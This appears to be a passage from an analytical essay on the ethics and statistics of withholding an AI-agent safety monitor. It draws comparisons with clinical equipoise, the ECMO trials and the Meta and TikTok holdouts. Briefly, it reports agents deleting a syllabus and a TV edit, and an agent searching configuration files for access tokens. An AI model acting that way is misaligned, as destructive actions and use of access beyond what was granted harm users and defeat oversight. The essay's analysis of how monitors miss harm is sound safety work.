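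The calculations so far use a single cost for each harm, but one class of flagged actions can cause both small and ruinous losses. Suppose a release costs $100 with probability 5% and $10 million with probability 1 in 100,000. The small losses add $5 to the expected cost and the ruinous ones add $100, about 95% of the total.

In a trial of 600 releases, about 30 cause a small loss. The true average cost is $105 per release, but there is a 99.4% chance that the trial includes no disaster. The operator then typically estimates a cost of $5 per release, with a 95% interval from about $3 to $7. If a wrong block costs $20, an operator with this estimate will stop blocking these actions and take an average net loss of about $86 on each one. In the other 0.6% of trials, a disaster pushes the estimate above $16,000, about 160 times the true cost.

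By the rule of three, 600 releases without a disaster still leave open a disaster rate of up to 1 in 200, which at $10 million per disaster is an expected loss of $50,000 per release. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 96 disasters, at a cost of $960 million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) pointed out that random testing of AI agents is likely to miss rare, severe failures even when they make up most of the expected loss.

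Insurance data suggest that cyber losses have this lopsided shape. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 paid claims in the United States. The median loss was $83,000, while the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. The average was in seven figures, at least twelve times the median, and was higher than about 90% of the claims.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied more than 150 incidents that each hit several insured organizations. They used the number of victims as a proxy for economic loss and found that an event ten times as large is only five to seven times less likely. If that pattern holds, each tenfold step up in size adds more to the expected loss than the step below it.

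Under some such patterns, the average loss never converges as more losses are recorded. A tail index measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and a lower index means that extreme losses are more common. If the index is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. Real losses have a ceiling, such as the value of everything a company owns, but then the average depends heavily on where the ceiling is, which is hard to estimate from ordinary losses. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes power laws in which 92% of observations fall below the true average.

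These data come from companies' insured incidents, many of which were criminal attacks. A typical command a monitor blocks would do far less damage, and the losses from such commands may be less skewed.

Extrapolation might recover some of what a small trial misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a dangerous response, then project how the highest of these probabilities will grow with the number of queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This can help predict how often a model will attempt something dangerous, but the harm from an attempt also depends on the systems it reaches.

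### Can an operator pick out the minor actions?

Most flagged actions may be minor, and the operator could confine the trial to those. In the example above, excluding the disasters leaves an expected cost of $5 per release. A trial of 1,920 releases would estimate the rate of small losses to within 20%, for about $9,600. This answers the objection about extreme outcomes, provided the operator can tell in advance which actions are minor.

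Some of the relevant facts are available before an action runs. *CASEL* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents that use software tools, gives each tool a fixed severity score based on whether it can change data, what privileges it has, how sensitive the data are and how much value it can transfer. The controller then adjusts this score for the scale of each action, such as the number of records involved or how hard it would be to undo.

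Scoring the command is safer than judging by the task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Renumbering pages sounds harmless, but a rule that treats every deletion of files without a backup as serious would have kept that command out of a trial. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server, which an operator can also check beforehand.

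A severity score helps less when the first step is itself harmless. In the incident Anthropic described, the agent was only reading when it searched configuration files for access tokens. A score based on write access would rate that search as minor, although it could have led the agent to use someone else's credentials.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict such chains. They gave seven models recorded runs of office and household tasks and asked whether the current action, or one several steps later, would break a safety rule. Several models missed many more of the risky cases when they had to look further ahead. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because most steps were safe, so a model could score well by predicting that steps were safe.

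In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran each action an agent proposed in an isolated copy of the environment and checked the result before allowing it. The agent's safety score was 84.7 out of 100, compared with 76.8 without checks and 85.1 when a model only predicted the result. Violations still occurred later in the runs, so seeing the immediate effect of every action did not make the whole sequence safe. The study measured broken rules, and predicting how much harm a broken rule would cause is probably harder.

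The sorting would also have to keep 99% of potential disasters out of the trial to cut the expected cost of disasters in the example from $100 per release to $1. The operator would need millions of releases to confirm from outcomes that the sorting was this good.

An enforced limit on harm is more dependable than a forecast of it. If the operator releases an action only where the agent has no network access and a tested backup exists, the worst outcome is bounded even if the severity score is wrong. Restoring the environment after each release also stops an agent from building on what it gained earlier. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages, where an agent has failed all ten of its test attempts at each stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support the claim that it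 has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in real use than in the tests.

A trial confined in this way can still show that a monitor blocks too many minor actions, which may account for most of its wrong blocks. But in the example with rare disasters, the trial would cover the actions behind only $5 of the $105 expected cost. The operator would still not know how much the monitor saves by blocking the actions behind the other $100.

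## Clinical equipoise and the duty to protect

A trial that lets flagged actions through could do far more good than harm and still be wrong to run, because the people it harms may not be the people it helps. Doctors have argued about this problem for decades. A doctor owes each patient the best available care, but a randomized trial assigns treatments at random. If the doctor thinks one treatment is better, some patients will receive care that their own doctor considers inferior.

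A trial is usually considered acceptable under equipoise, which means genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. *The ethics of clinical trials* (Nardini, 2014) describes randomization under equipoise as a "fair bet" because no patient gives up a treatment known to be better. Ethicists disagree about who has to be uncertain.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Charles Fried, an American law professor, wrote about equipoise in a 1974 book on medical experiments. According to *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), his version allows a physician to offer a patient a place in a trial only if that physician is genuinely uncertain which treatment is preferable.

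Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that hardly any trial could meet this standard. If the evidence has to be exactly balanced, a hunch is enough to upset the balance, and people who design a trial of a new treatment usually have some reason to think it works. Early results can upset it too. If a small lead for one treatment makes it wrong to enroll the last pair of patients, then a difference in the first pair makes it wrong to enroll the second, because every pair adds the same amount to the statistical evidence.

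Freedman proposed a weaker condition, clinical equipoise, which is honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. A doctor may strongly prefer one treatment, provided that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman imagines investigators who admit they would want the new treatment for their own families. He still considers their trial ethical, because the standard for good medicine is what the profession accepts, and they have not yet convinced the profession that the new treatment is better.

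He also required that a successful trial be likely to end the disagreement. A trial fails this test if its conditions are so artificial that doctors would not act on the result, even if experts were divided when it began.

Engineers who built a monitor and believe in it could never run a holdout under Fried's rule, but under Freedman's they could if competent colleagues doubted that the blocks did any good.

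### The argument against release

Applied to a monitor, equipoise seems to rule out releasing anything:

1. An operator may withhold a protection at random only where experts disagree about whether it does more good than harm.
2. A flag means that an action is probably harmful, and experts agree on blocking actions that are probably harmful.
3. Therefore, an operator may not release flagged actions.

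The claim about flags is easier to attack, because a flag means only that a score passed a threshold. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 flagged actions were harmless.

Experts can still agree that blocking is worthwhile when the monitor's precision is low. If a harmful action wastes five hours and a wrong block wastes fifteen minutes, as assumed earlier, blocking is worthwhile whenever more than about 5% of flagged actions are harmful. Experts are more likely to disagree about how much harm a correct block prevents.

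Suppose skeptics think a correct block saves only one hour of work, because backups and access controls would prevent most of the damage anyway, while the monitor's supporters think it saves five. The table below divides the 1,000 flagged actions by score, with invented figures for each band. A negative value means that blocking wastes more time than it saves.

| Score | Flagged actions | Share harmful | Average value of a block, according to skeptics | Average value of a block, according to supporters |
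|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 400 | 10% | −7.5 minutes | +16.5 minutes |
| 60–79 | 300 | 40% | +15 minutes | +111 minutes |
| 80–100 | 300 | 80% | +45 minutes | +237 minutes |

The lowest band, scores from 50 to 59, is the only one where the two groups disagree about whether to block. At higher scores both would block, though they disagree about how much a block is worth. Clinical equipoise would therefore permit releases in the lowest band and forbid them above it. Freedman makes a similar allowance for patients, saying that results may disturb equipoise for one definable subgroup.

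Stripe releases payments most often when they score just above its cutoff, which roughly follows this pattern. It also occasionally releases payments that score near 100, which doesn't fit the pattern because hardly anyone doubts that those payments are fraudulent. An operator that stopped such releases would comply with equipoise but could no longer use inverse probability weighting to estimate the total harm among its flagged actions.

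It is harder to tell whether experts disagree about a monitor than about a drug. Thousands of doctors can form independent opinions about a drug, whereas few people outside a company know its monitor well, and those inside may have a stake in it. Hey, London and colleagues (2017), in *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?*, count both a split among experts and a lack of sufficient evidence as equipoise. An operator could abuse this by claiming equipoise for any class of actions that nobody has examined. Freedman, discussing quack cancer remedies, argues that a treatment without support among experts does not qualify for a trial, however much its believers demand one. Likewise, an operator who claims equipoise should be able to point to informed people with specific reasons to doubt a block, such as audits that found many wrong blocks or good outcomes from similar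 actions that the monitor allowed.

The requirement that a trial be able to settle the disagreement rules out more releases. If a class of actions is so rare that a trial would yield only a few outcomes, the trial exposes people to harm without convincing anyone. Confining releases to disposable copies of a project reduces the harm, but supporters of the monitor can reply that the results are weak evidence about production systems.

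### Newborns and the heart-lung machine

The argument so far depends on expert agreement being a reliable guide. Trials of a treatment for newborns show how hard that standard is to apply when lives are at stake and the evidence is poor.

Some newborns cannot get enough oxygen because high pressure in the blood vessels of their lungs restricts blood flow. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back, bypassing the heart and lungs. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, writes that by 1985 several hospitals had reported survival rates of 80% or better with ECMO, in infants the hospitals had given a 20% chance or less of surviving without it. None of these studies had a comparison group treated at the same time.

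| Trial | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Boston, published 1989, randomized phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Boston, published 1989, later phase | No infants assigned | 1 of 20 |
| United Kingdom, published 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan did not want to keep assigning infants to a treatment that looked worse as results came in, so they used adaptive allocation, which changes the odds of each treatment according to earlier outcomes. In effect, they drew each assignment from an urn that started with one ball for each treatment, then put the ball back. If the infant survived, they added a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant died, they added one for the other.

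The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died, which left three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next eight infants all drew ECMO and survived. Given those outcomes, the chance of drawing ECMO eight times in a row was 27%. An eleventh infant would then have had a one in 12 chance of conventional care. The team gave ECMO to two more infants after the planned ten, and both survived.

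As intended, the urn spared all but one infant from conventional care, but this left almost no basis for comparison. That one infant was also the sickest in the study. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its infants with the condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

Ware and his colleagues in Boston decided that this evidence did not justify routine use of ECMO, which skeptics feared might cause brain hemorrhages. But 11 of 13 severely ill infants had died at their two hospitals in 1982 and 1983, so they expected ECMO might do much better. They randomized infants evenly between ECMO and conventional treatment until four in either group had died, then assigned every later infant to the other treatment. The fourth death in the conventional group came after 19 infants had entered the trial.

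At that point, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Ware also calculated the chance that ECMO was the worse treatment as about 1% for someone who had started with no preference, and lower for someone who took the earlier deaths into account. He concluded that further randomization would be hard to defend, though some of his colleagues thought it should have continued. The statistician Donald Berry argued in a published comment that the evidence from before the Boston trial already made it unethical to assign infants to conventional care. In both American trials, investigators sought consent only from the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, and *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that the consent process was also controversial.

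Freedman's rule cannot resolve this dispute on its own, because someone has to judge which doubts are reasonable before counting them. Experts did disagree about ECMO, but Berry's objection implies that those who still had doubts were misreading the evidence.

The Boston results also give a reason to distrust confident predictions of what would happen without a protection. Judging by earlier records, about 85% of infants would die with conventional care, but 40% did in the trial. The groups were too small to establish a real difference, and Ware acknowledges that his team had found the 13 earlier infants by looking for a subgroup with high mortality. Still, doctors had at least seen those infants' outcomes, whereas experts who agree that flagged actions would have done damage have no outcomes to look at when a monitor blocks every one of those actions.

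British doctors remained unconvinced. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. The British trial, reported in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), enrolled 185 infants between 1993 and 1995 and stopped early because ECMO showed a clear advantage. If the infants assigned to conventional care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer would have died. Refusing to take part would not have gotten an infant ECMO, because the British centers had agreed to offer it to newborns only within the trial.

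A trial design that protects its own subjects can leave a dispute open and expose later patients to another trial. The Michigan trial had one infant in its comparison group, so it had little chance of settling the dispute. A larger American trial might still not have prevented the British one, since British doctors also worried about long-term disability.

### Does a lower release probability help?

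An operator that lowers the release probability as harmful outcomes accumulate is using adaptive allocation too. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that controversy over the ECMO trials largely kept such methods out of medicine for about 20 years, though prominent cancer trials have since revived them. The methods can also favor the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients in which one treatment worked 25% of the time and the other 35%. Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to substantially more patients in about 14% of the trials, compared with about 7% when each patient was assigned by a fair coin.

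Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, raises a more basic objection: if the evidence is strong enough to reduce a patient's chance of getting the worse treatment, why is it not strong enough to stop assigning that treatment altogether? Cutting a monitor's release probability from 5% to 0.1% reduces the total harm, but a person whose files are deleted by a released action loses just as much at either rate.

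The philosopher Alex London, whose argument Sim discusses, defends assigning treatments with unequal odds. He argues that if giving either treatment with certainty would be acceptable, so is choosing between them at random, whatever the odds. This defense works for flagged actions only if a reasonable expert would let the action through outright. A low release probability reduces the expected harm of a trial, but under equipoise it cannot make an impermissible release permissible.

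### Research is not therapy

Miller and Brody dispute the premise that protection may be withheld only where experts disagree. In *A critique of clinical equipoise*, they argue that research and therapy are fundamentally different activities and that medicine should abandon equipoise. In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (Miller and Brody, 2007), they argue that equipoise combines two separate principles. The first, which everyone accepts, is that a trial should address a question whose answer is unknown. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that no participant should receive a treatment known to be inferior. For example, researchers may not know whether a new antidepressant works better than a placebo, even though they know that existing drugs do. A placebo trial could answer that question while giving some patients inferior care.

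Miller and Brody also point out that a doctor treating a patient would never choose a drug by tossing a coin or avoid finding out which drug the patient was taking. Researchers do both in trials, so in Miller and Brody's view trials are not therapy, whatever the experts believe about the drugs. Many trials also include lumbar punctures or biopsies that carry some risk and serve only to measure results. If the value of knowledge can justify those risks, Miller and Brody see no reason why it could not justify a small risk from withholding treatment.

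Miller and Brody would replace equipoise with a rule against exploiting research subjects. A study has to seek valuable knowledge, and any risk that does not come with a benefit to the subject must not be excessive. In studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, researchers know they will make people sick. Miller and Brody accept these studies if they have scientific merit, an ethics board approves them, the researchers monitor the volunteers carefully, and the volunteers give informed consent. The infections typically clear up on their own or can be cured with drugs.

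This rule would require a monitor's operator to have a question whose answer could change which actions the monitor blocks. The operator would have to let through only flagged actions whose damage is small or reversible, submit the plan to independent reviewers, and have someone watching who can stop the trial. The people exposed would also have to agree, which is difficult when an agent's actions affect bystanders.

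The two rules can conflict. Suppose an agent tries to overwrite a file in a backed-up test project, and everyone expects this to destroy an hour of work. Equipoise forbids the release because nobody thinks it is a good idea. Miller and Brody's rule against exploitation could permit it if the owner agreed and the outcome would help improve the monitor. Now suppose experts disagree about whether blocking a certain change to a hospital's records system does any good. Equipoise could permit a release even though it might injure patients, but Miller and Brody's rule would forbid it if the risk were excessive.

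A weakness of their rule is that it doesn't define "excessive", and early commentators called it thinly developed. In the 2017 debate, Hey and colleagues defend equipoise because it lets patients enroll without worrying that they will be worse off. Rid and Miller reply that requiring equipoise was a mistake from the start.

International medical codes have moved toward a compromise. Różyńska (2021), in *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously*, explains that many such codes place the interests of the subject above those of science and society. The 1996 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a leading code of research ethics, ruled out placebos wherever a proven treatment existed. According to Nardini, a later version allows them in such cases if there are compelling scientific reasons and patients face no risk of serious or irreversible harm. A similar standard for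 monitors would permit some releases that experts consider mistakes, such as the overwritten file, but not those that could expose a password or destroy the only copy of a database.

### Does an AI company have a doctor's duty?

If equipoise comes from a doctor's duty to a patient, it may not apply to a company and its users. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* (Binik, Weijer and colleagues, 2011) considers a similar problem in trials that randomize whole schools, clinics or communities, where the researchers often treat nobody. It describes the doctor's relationship to a patient as fiduciary, meaning that a person entrusts an interest they cannot protect to someone more powerful, who must then act for that person's benefit.

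Some users of AI agents are in roughly this position. A person who cannot read shell commands and lets an agent run them depends on the company's monitor much as a patient depends on a doctor's knowledge. A professional programmer depends on it less, because they can write their own rules or go back to approving each command. A company that monitors its own agents on its own machines has no user to protect, though it may still have customers whose data are at risk.

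Binik and colleagues argue that equipoise can apply even without a doctor. Citizens who take part in research trust the state to protect them, and the state does this partly through research ethics committees. Their argument would extend to a holdout only if the people exposed had similar protection, so a company relying on equipoise would need independent reviewers to judge whether experts really disagreed.

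A company also has obligations that do not depend on a special relationship. Binik and colleagues cite a reply to Miller and Brody that some norms, such as the prohibitions on murder and fraud, apply to every activity. A company that says its monitor blocks mass deletions and then secretly releases some misleads the users who rely on that promise. If it supplies both the agent and the monitor, it also does more than a doctor who withholds a treatment, because the damage comes from its own product rather than from an illness. This is a reason to hold the company to a stricter standard than the doctor, even if its users are less vulnerable than patients.

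The case is different for a monitor the company has not yet introduced. Binik and colleagues argue that a comparison group given only usual care is not at a disadvantage while experts disagree about the new intervention. If agents already run without the monitor, a company could switch it on in randomly chosen sessions and leave it off in the rest. Unlike a release, this would not take an existing protection away from anyone.

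### When the researcher sees the danger

Even if a trial begins ethically, researchers may later see that someone is about to be harmed. *Environmental Health Research and the Observer's Dilemma* (Resnik, 2009) discusses scientists who study people exposed to hazards in their daily lives. Its example is a study of whether the insecticide DDT causes pregnancy loss in villages that spray it indoors against malaria. If the researchers warn the women, the women may avoid DDT, which could affect the results. The villages might even stop spraying, and malaria could spread. If the researchers stay silent, they watch people face a danger without warning them.

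Resnik distinguishes risks that a study creates from those that people would face without it. American regulations on research generally cover only the risks a study creates. Resnik argues that everyone has some duty to help others and that expertise may increase it. He rejects the minimalist view that researchers must avoid causing harm but have no duty to rescue people from dangers they observe. The duty is not absolute, so he advises researchers to consider how strong the evidence is, how serious the harm would be, whether people could use the information, and how a warning would affect the study and the community. Scientists who measure lead in homes, for example, should tell families about unsafe levels, because the damage from lead is well documented.

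A company testing a new monitor might have it record flags without blocking anything, much as the kidney trial logged silent alerts. The agents would have acted the same way without the test, so the test resembles the DDT study. But if an engineer reading the log sees that an agent is about to delete the only copy of a customer's records, the engineer should step in by Resnik's criteria, because the evidence is strong, the harm is serious, and a warning takes little effort.

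The duty is clearer for a release, because the operator created the risk by lifting a block. Even on the minimalist view, the operator has to limit harm that its own study causes. If staff see a released action starting to do damage, they should stop it.

Stopping the damage also makes harm harder to measure. Suppose an operator releases 100 actions, ten begin to do damage, and staff stop eight in time. If the operator counts only completed damage, it will measure a harm rate of 2%, although 10% would have done harm without intervention. The operator can correct the rate by counting the eight stopped actions as harmful, but it will not know how much damage they would have done.

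## A/B testing, consent and the people affected

Online companies rarely ask users before running A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that social media platforms do not seek users' consent for these tests and seldom tell them about it. An operator could call releasing flagged actions another A/B test, but the best-known defense of A/B testing covers only some of those releases.

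### When both options are acceptable for everyone

In 2018, the education company Pearson drew criticism for an experiment with its math and computer science software, which showed encouraging messages to students at some schools but not at others as they worked. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks such criticism is often misplaced. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) points out that apparently nobody had complained when no students saw the messages, and that users would probably not have complained if all students had seen them.

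Meyer argues that if a company may give everyone A, and may also give everyone B, then it does nothing worse by giving each to half of them, since everyone receives something the company could have given them anyway. The users have not consented to the test, but they would not have consented to a universal policy either. Unlike a universal policy, the test also lets the company learn which option is better. Pearson's students attempted more problems without the messages, so a company that trusted its instincts might have made the software worse for everybody.

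Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not cover tests in which one option is known to be inferior, or tests of options that people have good reason to choose between for themselves, such as two cancer operations with different side effects.

### Do people object to the test or to what it contains?

Meyer and colleagues suspected that people judge tests more harshly than the policies being tested. In their first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The director either prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, hangs posters in every treatment room, or randomly assigns patients to a badge or a poster. Each participant read about one of these decisions and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for badges, 4.35 for posters, and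 2.74 for the test.

The team ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants and found the same pattern in most of the scenarios. Health workers reacted much as the public did. People were also inconsistent about consent. In the four experiments where the researchers analyzed written comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a universal policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

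Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves desserts containing either milk or peanuts. If 30% of customers cannot tolerate milk and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, though none of them minds experiments as such. Seven of the scenarios that Meyer's team tested fit this explanation fairly well:

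| Scenario | Object to A | Object to B | A and B added | Object to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
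| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

In no scenario did the share of people objecting to the test clearly exceed the combined shares objecting to each policy. However, that sum is the most the dessert explanation could produce, because it counts people who object to both policies twice, and presumably some do. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore used new ratings from 99 people to estimate how often people object to both. They calculated that participants would have given the policy they liked less an average rating of 3.44, about the same as the 3.48 they gave the tests.

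*Critical Condition* (2019), by the same three researchers, had reached a similar conclusion from six studies. When people accepted every policy in a corporate experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception or unequal outcomes. When they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, though less strongly than the policy. Simonsohn gives an example in *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, an interview published by his business school, Esade. People accept a test in which an employer pays some workers to go to the gym, but reject one in which the employer fines workers for not going, because they object to the fine.

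To settle the dispute, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people each rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than whichever policy they liked less. For the hospital reminders, the test averaged 3.33 and the less-liked policy 3.63. The exception was self-driving cars, where the test averaged 3.62 and the less-liked policy 3.31. Overall, 24% of participants called the test inappropriate but neither of the policies, which the dessert explanation cannot account for. But 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options, while 44% ranked it as the worst.

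Later studies suggest the reaction depends on the question being tested. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated a trial comparing two options below the option they liked less. But on average, people showed no significant aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs or vaccines. One possible reason is that nobody could assume doctors already knew the answer.

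A European and American team questioned whether aversion to experiments is general. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, the team found this aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six studies with different wording and participants from more countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the six studies changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The longer descriptions in those studies may have tired the participants.

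So a substantial minority of people seem to object to some tests of policies they would accept individually. But these studies asked about imaginary decisions, and Meyer's team deliberately chose policies that most people found acceptable, so the results are a poor guide to how people would react to a company that withholds a working safeguard. The finding about gym fines is more relevant to that case.

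### Would the operator remove the block for everyone?

For a monitor, option A is to block every flagged action of a certain kind, and option B is to let them all through. Suppose a monitor blocks commands that empty temporary folders, and the operator would be willing to drop that rule entirely. By Meyer's argument, the operator may also drop it for a random half of those commands and see what happens.

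Suppose the monitor blocks commands that delete customer databases. Meyer's argument can't justify letting 5% of them through, because no responsible operator would let all of them through. Releasing 5% would do about a twentieth of the damage of releasing them all, but the argument requires that everyone get something acceptable, and losing a database is not acceptable.

An operator can't easily justify leaving people without protection by pointing out that everyone did without the monitor until recently. A dispute over lead paint shows why. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* (Resnik, 2008) describes a trial in which researchers in Baltimore compared different amounts of lead removal in the homes of low-income families with young children. Some homes got only partial removal, although full removal was the standard way to protect children. Critics compared this to denying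 patients an effective treatment. Defenders answered that many families and landlords could not afford full removal, that the families got some protection, and that the researchers were not their doctors.

The defenders were comparing the trial with what many such families would otherwise have had. That comparison might help justify introducing a new monitor to some users before others. It does not help justify letting through actions that an existing monitor has flagged, because without the trial the monitor would have blocked them. Some of the affected users may also have stopped keeping backups because they trusted the monitor.

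### Meta's seven-day delay

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs a holdout in which it delays enforcement by up to seven days on a small subset of content that breaks its rules. It compares this subset with content it has acted on, and uses the results to measure how far enforcement reduces problems such as hate speech and to decide where to invest. It never delays enforcement for severe violations such as images of child exploitation.

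This holdout probably does not pass Meyer's test. Option B would be to leave all but the most severe violations up for a week, which few people would accept as a general policy. Meta has to argue instead that the harm is limited and the knowledge is worth having.

The first part of that defense is hard to check because Meta's public explanation includes no figures for the share of content held out or the number of people who see it. The seven-day cap limits how long a post stays up but not how many people see it. A post can spread widely within hours, and removing it later does not help people who have already read it.

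The cap also limits what Meta can learn. A week is long enough to count views, complaints and copies of a post, but not to find out whether months of exposure to such posts drive people away or change how they treat each other.

### TikTok's control group

TikTok withheld a safeguard from selected people instead of selected posts. In 2021, the company developed changes to its recommendation system meant to stop it from showing users one potentially harmful video after another on subjects such as sadness, loneliness or extreme dieting. That December, it announced it was testing ways to do this.

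The public learned about the control group in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok document from 2023. TikTok had handed over the document in a lawsuit, and a court had sealed it. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that the company switched off the safeguard for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people at the time. The document calls the decision "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

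The document also reviews the account of a 16-year-old boy in New York State. TikTok randomly selected him for the experiment on January 25, 2022, and he died by suicide in February. In his last two weeks he viewed 7,563 videos. According to the internal review, 73% of them had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's rules. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) identifies these as rules against normalizing suicide or self-harm. The review states that the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design".

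The fact that he was in the control group does not show that the safeguard would have prevented his death. That depends on how many of those videos the safeguard would have replaced and how the change would have affected him. Comparing the two groups could at best estimate the average number of videos replaced, and no experiment can show what would have happened to one person in the other group. The videos that broke TikTok's rules are a partly separate issue, because TikTok was supposed to remove them whether or not they came in a long run of similar ones.

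The decision to run the experiment can still be judged by what TikTok knew at the time. TikTok had built the safeguard because it thought repeated exposure might be harmful, then withheld the safeguard from a group that included minors. If those facts make the decision wrong, it would have been wrong even if nobody in the group had died.

In a letter dated August 19, 2026, U.S. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked TikTok's executives 13 questions. They called the decision "depraved" but conceded that testing whether a safeguard works is common practice. They objected to measuring a safeguard's effect on engagement and to including minors. Their questions include whether TikTok assessed the risks beforehand, whether it considered excluding minors, and whether it had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because it might reduce engagement.

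TikTok did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the letter. In an earlier statement, it said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and was investing in systems and staff to remove content that breaks its rules.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and later added the experiment to her complaint. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that she accuses the company of giving users in such tests an experience that is "less safe by design". In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that its tests may include "a portion of platform traffic that continued to receive the original experience". It denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

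TikTok's answer resembles the operator's reply about the time before the monitor. TikTok is right that the control group kept a feed that everyone had used before. But if the new feed was safer, TikTok's choice left those users less safe than they could have been.

The amended complaint makes a separate allegation about Algo Refresh, a tool meant to reset a user's recommendations. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), the state claims that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. Those users allegedly believed they had reset their feeds, while TikTok studied how long they stayed and the effect on advertising revenue. The complaint quotes a product manager who objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with the tool's purpose of giving users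 control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

If the allegation is true, this test was harder to defend than the first. Users in the first experiment had not asked for the safeguard, but these users had looked for protection and thought they had it. Meyer's argument does not justify this test, because giving everyone a safety button that does nothing would obviously be unacceptable. An operator would do something similar if it showed users that their monitor was on while secretly letting some flagged actions through.

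### Comparing the two holdouts

| | Meta's enforcement holdout | TikTok's 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure and improve enforcement | At least partly to measure the effect on engagement |
| Size | A "small subset" of violating content | 10% of US users, about 15 million people |
| Duration | At most seven days per item | Began in 2021; the senators asked when it ended |
| Severity limits | Never delays action on severe violations | None reported |
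| Minors | Not addressed in Meta's explanation | Included |
| Disclosure | Public explanation of the practice | Announced the testing but not the control group |

The comparison favors Meta, but it is between Meta's description of its own practice and a document that became public through a lawsuit. A leaked review of Meta's worst case might look different.

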